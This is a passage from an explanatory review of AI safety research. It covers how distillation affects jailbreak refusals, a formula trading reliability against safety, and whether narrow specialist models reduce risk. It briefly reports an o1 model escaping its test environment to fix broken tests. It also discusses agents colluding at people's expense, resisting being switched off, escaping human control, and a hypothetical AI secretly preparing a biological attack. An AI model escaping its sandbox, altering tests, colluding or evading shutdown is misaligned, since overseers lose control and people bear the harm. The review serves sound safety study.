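In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether good safeguards can also pass from teacher to student, using OpenAI's o1-mini as the teacher. (They are a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who studied overconfidence.) They gave o1-mini about 28,000 dangerous requests in ten languages and fine-tuned three small models on its replies, which were mostly refusals.

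They then gave each student 3,150 other dangerous requests, also in ten languages, and had GPT-4o judge the answers. On this test, o1-mini gave unsafe answers 3.1% of the time. The table shows the students' rates.

| Student | Before distillation | After training on all replies | After training on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
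| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

All three students became less safe after training on the full set of replies. Repeated runs confirmed the result for Gemma and Qwen, but Llama's increase was small enough to be due to chance. The rate also rose by 0.9 to 8.4 points in three larger students, which had 12 billion to 14 billion parameters.

The researchers suggest several causes. About a third of o1-mini's replies were what they call boundary examples, which discuss a sensitive subject carefully instead of declining. A small student may learn from these to engage with such subjects without learning where to stop. It may also have magnified the teacher's few failures. Zhang, Liu and colleagues most emphasize catastrophic forgetting, in which narrow training erases some of what a model had already learned, including from its safety training.

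A follow-up experiment suggests that the boundary examples made the students less safe. New Llama and Qwen students trained only on simple refusals became safer than they were before training, and the new Gemma student deteriorated less. Removing the boundary examples also made the dataset smaller, which may have contributed to these results.

Simple refusals did not prevent the loss of other abilities. Scores on GSM8K, a test of school-level mathematics, fell by 4 to 9 points. A hospital that trained its assistant this way would need to recheck its dose calculations and test whether it had started refusing harmless questions.

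### Teaching the reasons for a refusal

In *EASE*, Shi, Wang and colleagues got much better results by distilling the reasoning behind refusals. Their teacher was a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. For each dangerous request, it received a written policy for that kind of danger, reasoned about whether to comply, and gave a final reply. Software discarded harmful replies. The student trained on the request, the reasoning and the reply, but not the policy, so it had to learn to apply the rules without seeing them.

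The researchers then looked for disguised requests that a student without this reasoning still answered. In a second round of training, the new student learned to reason about such requests, but to respond without reasoning first to ordinary questions and obviously dangerous ones, which saves time on a phone or other small device.

The table shows how often students gave unsafe answers on WildJailbreak, a test of disguised dangerous requests. The students in the middle column trained on the final replies without the reasoning.

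| Student | Before training | Refusals only | EASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 42.8% | 23.3% | 6.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 46.7% | 18.5% | 5.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.5% | 12.7% | 3.4% |

GSM8K scores changed by less than half a point with EASE. The safety figures may make the models look somewhat safer than they are, because the same safety classifier filtered the training replies and judged the test answers. The second round of training also used examples from the WildJailbreak collection. On dangerous requests that people had sent to ChatGPT, the EASE students still gave unsafe answers 8–12% of the time, down from 29–40%.

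A stronger teacher wasn't always better. The 14-billion-parameter model taught a small student better than DeepSeek's much larger R1 did, which fits the capacity gap found in ordinary distillation. A seven-billion-parameter teacher did worse, even after the researchers removed its harmful replies.

Plain refusals made Shi and colleagues' student models safer, whereas o1-mini's replies made Zhang, Liu and colleagues' student models less safe. The studies used different languages, tests and replies, and Shi and colleagues' models had more room to improve. Together with the experiment on simple refusals, these results suggest that distillation can preserve or improve safeguards if developers choose the teacher's replies carefully.

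Neither study then trained its students in a specialist subject. Such training could undo the benefit, since O'Brien and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly broke safeguards added after pretraining. A hospital should therefore test its assistant's refusals after the last round of medical training.

### A formula for safety and usefulness

A model that refuses every request is safe but useless, so operators need to measure both safety and usefulness. In *Reliability-Safety Trade-off in AI Distillation*, Du, Yi and colleagues (2026) use methods from statistical physics to relate the two. They define reliability, $R$, as the chance that a model answers an ordinary request, whether or not the answer is correct, and safety, $S$, as the chance that it refuses a hazardous request or otherwise responds safely.

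Their model uses the logit of a probability, $\ln[u/(1-u)]$, which is zero at 50% and rises without limit as the probability approaches 100%. (Elsewhere, "logit" refers to a language model's raw score for a token.) Two numbers determine how the model behaves. $K$ measures how well it distinguishes hazardous requests from ordinary ones, and $b$ is its general tendency to refuse:

$$\text{logit}(R) = \tfrac{K}{2} - b, \qquad \text{logit}(S) = \tfrac{K}{2} + b$$

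Adding the two equations removes $b$:

$$\text{logit}(R) + \text{logit}(S) = K$$

An operator who makes the model more cautious raises $b$, which increases safety and reduces reliability while $K$ stays the same. With $K = 3.47$, the formula gives these combinations:

| Hazardous requests refused | Ordinary requests answered |
|---|---|
| 85% | 85% |
| 95% | 63% |
| 99% | 25% |

To reach 95% on both, the model would need a $K$ of about 5.9. It would have to become better at telling the two kinds of request apart, because adjusting its caution can't achieve this.

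The value 3.47 comes from an earlier experiment on a language model with an adjustable refusal threshold. Du and colleagues read the results from a published graph and calculated $K$ at each setting. The values stayed close to the average, with a standard deviation of 0.16. This supports the formula for one model at different levels of caution, but the experiment didn't involve distillation.

### What the formula predicts for distillation

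Du and colleagues extend the model by adding a pull from the teacher. For each kind of request, let $m$ be the teacher's chance of answering minus its chance of refusing, and let $\gamma$ be the strength of the student's tendency to match the teacher. Distillation then changes the logit of the student's chance of answering by:

$$B = 2\,\text{arctanh}(m\tanh\gamma)$$

Suppose a student starts with 85% reliability and 85% safety, and $\gamma$ is 0.5. If the teacher answers 95% of ordinary requests and refuses 95% of hazardous ones, $m$ is 0.9 for ordinary requests and −0.9 for hazardous ones. The student's logits for reliability and safety both rise by 0.89, which takes each to about 93%. If the teacher instead answers 95% of both kinds of request, the student's reliability still rises to 93%, but its safety falls to 70%. A teacher's effect on safety therefore can't be inferred from its skill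 at ordinary tasks.

Du and colleagues also consider repeated distillation, in which each student becomes the teacher of a smaller one. At each step, the reduction in size weakens the model's ability to distinguish hazards, while the teacher restores some of it. They predict that if the losses are too large, $K$ falls to zero, and the model refuses hazardous requests no more often than ordinary ones. If the teachers' influence is strong enough, $K$ settles at a stable level. In some conditions, the outcome depends on whether the first teacher's $K$ was above a threshold. They don't test these predictions on distilled models.

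The o1-mini experiment doesn't fit the basic formula, which predicts that any teacher that refuses more than half of hazardous requests will make its student safer. o1-mini gave unsafe answers to only 3.1% of the test requests, yet students trained on all its replies became less safe. The formula assumes that distillation only moves a student towards the teacher's decisions, so it leaves out the damage that training can do to safeguards the student already had.

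## Whether narrow models lower the risks from AI as a whole

If a hospital replaces its general assistant with ten specialist models, and each one stays within its subject and flags questions it can't answer reliably, the hospital is probably safer. The effect on everyone else depends on who still trains and runs general models, how operators connect the specialist models, and who can copy them.

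### Many bounded services instead of one agent

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that a large collection of AI systems could be as capable as a single agent that can do almost anything, improves itself and pursues its own goals. People discussing very advanced AI often assume such an agent. In Drexler's model, comprehensive AI services, each system performs a bounded task, meaning one with limits on its scope, resources and duration. One of the services is developing new ones, so the collection can grow until it covers nearly everything people want done.

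Drexler also sketches how the collection could act as a whole. Software would represent each request and service as a long list of numbers, with similar lists for similar tasks, and send each request to the service whose list matched it most closely. A request to translate a discharge letter into Turkish would go to a translation service. If no service was close enough, a development service would adapt an existing one or build a new one, which would take longer.

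The argument for narrow models starts from the jobs people want AI to do, such as driving a car or caring for a patient, none of which requires every ability. A chemical company doesn't teach its chemists accounting, because the two subjects have little to do with each other. Keeping development separate from use also helps with safety. A finished translation model plays no part in building AI and doesn't change while people use it, so engineers can test it thoroughly before release.

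Drexler lists distillation as a way to constrain a system without understanding its internal workings, because a smaller model can hold less information. But a small student model that starts as a general model may keep much of its information about other subjects.

He doesn't think a bounded task requires bounded knowledge, either. His main example is translation, where a good system needs to know about history, sport and chemistry even though it only turns one text into another. A large general model could therefore count as a service if its operator gave it a single job. This makes the services model a weaker argument for small specialists than it first appears, because it supports limits on tasks, and many models with those limits still answer off-topic questions when users disguise them.

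Drexler also does not claim that services would be safe in themselves. He sees no clear line between safe services and unsafe general agents. Services that develop AI would make general agents easier to build, and he expects someone to build them unless others actively prevent it. He hopes that by then advanced security services will have made the world better able to cope with them.

### Why people may still choose general agents

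*Reframing Superintelligence* says that general agents offer no compelling value, but buyers may disagree. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* considers AI that only provides information, with people approving and carrying out every action. It argues that agents will have an economic advantage because they are better at acting. If two patients are booked for the same scanner appointment, a tool can only alert the staff, while an agent can rebook one of the patients immediately.

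According to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, AI companies are already trying to build agents because their users want them. It also argues that developers can't simply choose to build a docile tool, because training a model to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1 model, which escaped its test environment to fix broken tests.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues favour specialisation but describe other commercial pressures towards breadth. A company may take over its suppliers' work when contracts with them are expensive or hard to specify. Software can also become more valuable when it connects to the company's other products, which encourages all-in-one packages such as Microsoft 365. They object that this concentrates market power and allows one security failure to affect many customers. But much of the harm falls on other people, so a buyer may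 ignore it.

Drexler's model allows for agents, as long as their tasks are bounded. The hospital could use one that rebooks scans and does nothing else. He accepts that competition may push armies and traders to let AI make fast tactical decisions. He thinks the pressure to hand over strategic decisions is weak because speed matters less, the stakes are higher and people have time to evaluate advice.

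This is a good argument that people could get most of the benefits of AI without general agents. It doesn't show that they will choose to, especially if one general agent is easier to set up than 50 bounded ones. This objection makes specialists less likely to replace general agents without regulation or lower costs, but it doesn't make any specialist less safe.

### Specialists joined by a planner

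Lower costs may instead lead developers to build general agents out of specialists. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, a 2025 position paper from the chip company NVIDIA, argues that agents use language models mostly for a few narrow, repetitive tasks. It proposes giving these tasks to small models, which are cheaper to run, and using a large general model where an agent needs broad conversational ability. Developers could train the small models on records of the large model's earlier work. An agent built this way would contain many specialists but could do as much as one that used only the large model.

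In principle, there may be no limit to what narrow parts can do together. El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite the Church-Turing thesis, which holds that a machine can carry out any computation by combining very simple operations. Their definition of a general system counts the tasks that outside users can request, so 50 specialists behind a single chat window would qualify.

Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI system needs three things to escape human control: intelligence (which includes knowledge), goals, and the means to act on the world. Removing any one of these should prevent most of the danger. A specialist has little knowledge outside its subject, but combining specialists could bring the risk back, because a planner could draw on the knowledge of 20 of them while keeping track of a goal and using software tools to act.

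Even a system without goals can become part of an agent. Bengio and colleagues warn that someone could repeatedly ask their proposed Scientist AI what an agent would do to achieve a goal, then have other software act on the answers. A car-repair model would be much less useful for this, but a planner could ask it about cars and consult other models about everything else.

Drexler replies that a system with separate parts is easier to control than a single large network. When a planner sends a job to a coding specialist, the operator can record the request, limit the information it contains and have another system check the result. A single network may divide its work in a similar way, but the division is hidden. In one translation system he describes, thousands of small subnetworks took on different aspects of language during training, without anyone assigning these roles.

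These advantages help only if operators use them. A company that adopts small models to save money may not pay for the extra checks. El-Mhamdi and colleagues also warn that developers who build on ready-made general components may understand less about what their own systems can do. Having narrow parts is therefore not enough to show that a combined system is safe. A safety case for the hospital's ten specialists would have to cover the planner and everything the planner and specialists can do together.

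### Collusion between narrow agents

Agents could also cooperate without a planner and without being programmed to. Bengio and colleagues argue that two agents will have a reason to collude whenever working together at people's expense makes both agents' goals easier to achieve. Suppose a hospital rewards one agent for never running out of supplies and another for approving orders quickly. Both do well if the second agent approves enormous orders without checking them, and the hospital pays for the waste.

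The concern is greater if the agents have complementary skills and try to avoid being switched off. An agent good at persuasion and one good at programming could do things together that neither could do alone. Bengio and colleagues add that a narrow agent might find a way to create a more capable version of itself.

Drexler thinks collusion is fragile and that designers can prevent it, because it depends on conditions they control:

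| Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when |
|---|---|
| Few systems are involved | Many systems are involved |
| It works even if some systems don't take part | A single defector can ruin it |
| The systems have similar histories and goals | The systems differ, and some have opposing goals |
| They interact repeatedly and can observe each other | Each makes a single decision and sees little of the others |
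| They all know that these conditions hold | They lack shared knowledge of their situation |

Suppose ten AI reviewers check a deceptive plan, and any one of them can expose it. If each has a 50% chance of missing it, independently of the others, the plan gets past all ten about once in 1,000 attempts. If they all have the same weakness and always decide alike, it gets past them half the time.

Distillation can make AI reviewers more alike, because models distilled from the same teacher may share its mistakes and hidden preferences. An operator can reduce this risk by using reviewers from different model families, but having them specialize in different subjects wouldn't be enough.

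Drexler's argument works best for systems that answer separate questions and keep no memory between them. The hospital's ordering and approval agents deal with each other every day, so they meet more of the conditions for collusion. Both sides argue mainly from theory, and neither measures how often distilled specialists would collude. The possibility of collusion limits the argument for narrow models but doesn't defeat it. Two agents that know only about supplies could waste a lot of money together, but they couldn't break into the hospital's bank account. Designers need to consider what the agents could do together as well as alone.

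### Dependence on a general teacher

Someone has to build a capable teacher model before distilling a specialist from it. Bengio and colleagues suggest having a generalist model write synthetic training data in one domain for a narrow student. They expect strong assurance that the student can't escape human control by itself, even if it outperforms people in its subject, as long as developers avoid domains such as persuasion and hacking.

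The teacher in this proposal is a safe generalist without goals of its own, which Bengio and colleagues are still trying to develop. In practice, developers distill from ordinary general models, as Hitachi did. Making the student narrow doesn't protect the teacher's owner from theft, misuse or loss of control of the teacher, and an accident involving the teacher could affect people who use only the student.

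Demand for specialists could even strengthen the business case for training powerful general models. Training a teacher model to distill a single specialist is inefficient, but a company could use the same teacher to produce hundreds of specialists to sell.

Distillation could also reduce the number of people with access to the teacher. A company could keep its general model for a small, closely supervised team and give everyone else specialist models. But distillation doesn't require this, and DeepSeek released R1 along with the smaller models distilled from it.

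The world couldn't rely on distilled specialists instead of general models, because distilling a specialist requires a general model as its teacher. A hospital can still argue for using a specialist, since its choice has little effect on whether the teacher exists. Specialists that developers train directly on data from their field, such as AlphaFold, don't depend on a general model.

### Specialists in dangerous subjects

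Keeping narrow systems away from persuasion and hacking doesn't address a model's most direct danger, which is that a person could misuse its knowledge. A model specialized in virology might have no knowledge of computer security and no goals of its own, which would make it unlikely to escape human control. But a person who wanted to cause an epidemic could use the model's knowledge and supply the goal, the planning and the laboratory.

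Such a model could be more dangerous than a generalist of the same size, because its training would concentrate on viruses. It might also be small enough to run on the user's own computer, where no company would see the questions.

Defence could be slow even if the defenders had better AI. Bengio and colleagues describe a superintelligent system that secretly prepares a biological attack and releases a contagious, lethal virus. AI might help scientists design a vaccine quickly, but clinical trials and mass production could still take months or years. The same delay would apply if a person released the virus with help from a specialist virology model. Drexler expects advanced AI services to help malicious people, though he thinks the services could also help others detect and stop those people.

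Narrowness alone therefore doesn't make a model safe, because a model can specialize in a dangerous subject. A model is still safer if it lacks dangerous knowledge, and separate specialists could make that knowledge easier to control. A developer could provide the virology model only to approved laboratories and the car-repair model to anyone. With a single general model, safeguards would have to restrict the knowledge by user and by request. This works only if the car-repair model really lacks the dangerous knowledge, which its developers would have to check by trying to restore it through retraining.

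### Copying and unauthorised distillation

Small models are easy to copy. At two bytes each, three billion parameters take up about six gigabytes and fit on a cheap memory stick. A company that runs a general model on its own machines can monitor its use, close a user's account and correct a fault for everyone at once. It can't do any of these things for copies of a specialist on other people's computers, and those people can remove the filters or retrain the model.

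Easy copying matters most for specialists that can do more than they are allowed to do, and much less for models that never learned anything dangerous. Copying also adds little risk if the specialist was built from a general model that anyone can download, unless the specialist's training added dangerous knowledge. Because copying is easy, the argument for narrow models applies only to specialists that would be acceptable for anyone to have.

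Outsiders can also copy a teacher model's abilities without getting its weights, because distillation needs only the teacher's written answers. A developer who sells access to a model therefore can't fully control who trains a student on its answers, or in what subject. Stanford's Alpaca project showed in 2023 how cheap this can be, and someone who hides their identity may ignore terms that prohibit it.

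A provider can make distillation harder by withholding token probabilities and written reasoning, but it still has to give customers answers, which can be used as training data. It can also look for accounts that request unusual amounts of text. This monitoring will probably work better against someone copying a broad range of abilities than against someone building a specialist, who may need only a few hundred examples, as the Düzce University assistant did.

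Unauthorised distillation may also work best for making narrow copies. Gudibande and colleagues' imitation models improved little on tasks their training data didn't cover, so an outsider is unlikely to reproduce a whole general model cheaply, but could cover a single subject much more thoroughly.

The teacher's safeguards offer some protection, because a teacher that refuses questions about making a virus more contagious gives a student no answers to learn from. But the student can still learn related skills from the teacher's harmless answers, and, like the students trained on o1-mini's replies, it may not inherit the refusals. Someone who distils a model in secret also has little reason to publish a safety case or let others test the result.

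Unauthorised distillation weakens the idea that a company can reduce overall risk by choosing which specialists to release, because anyone who can question its general model can try to make others. It doesn't make a hospital's own specialist less safe. The company would have more control if it kept the general model private and offered the public only a car-repair specialist that declined other questions, because a student model trained on its answers would learn little except how to repair cars.
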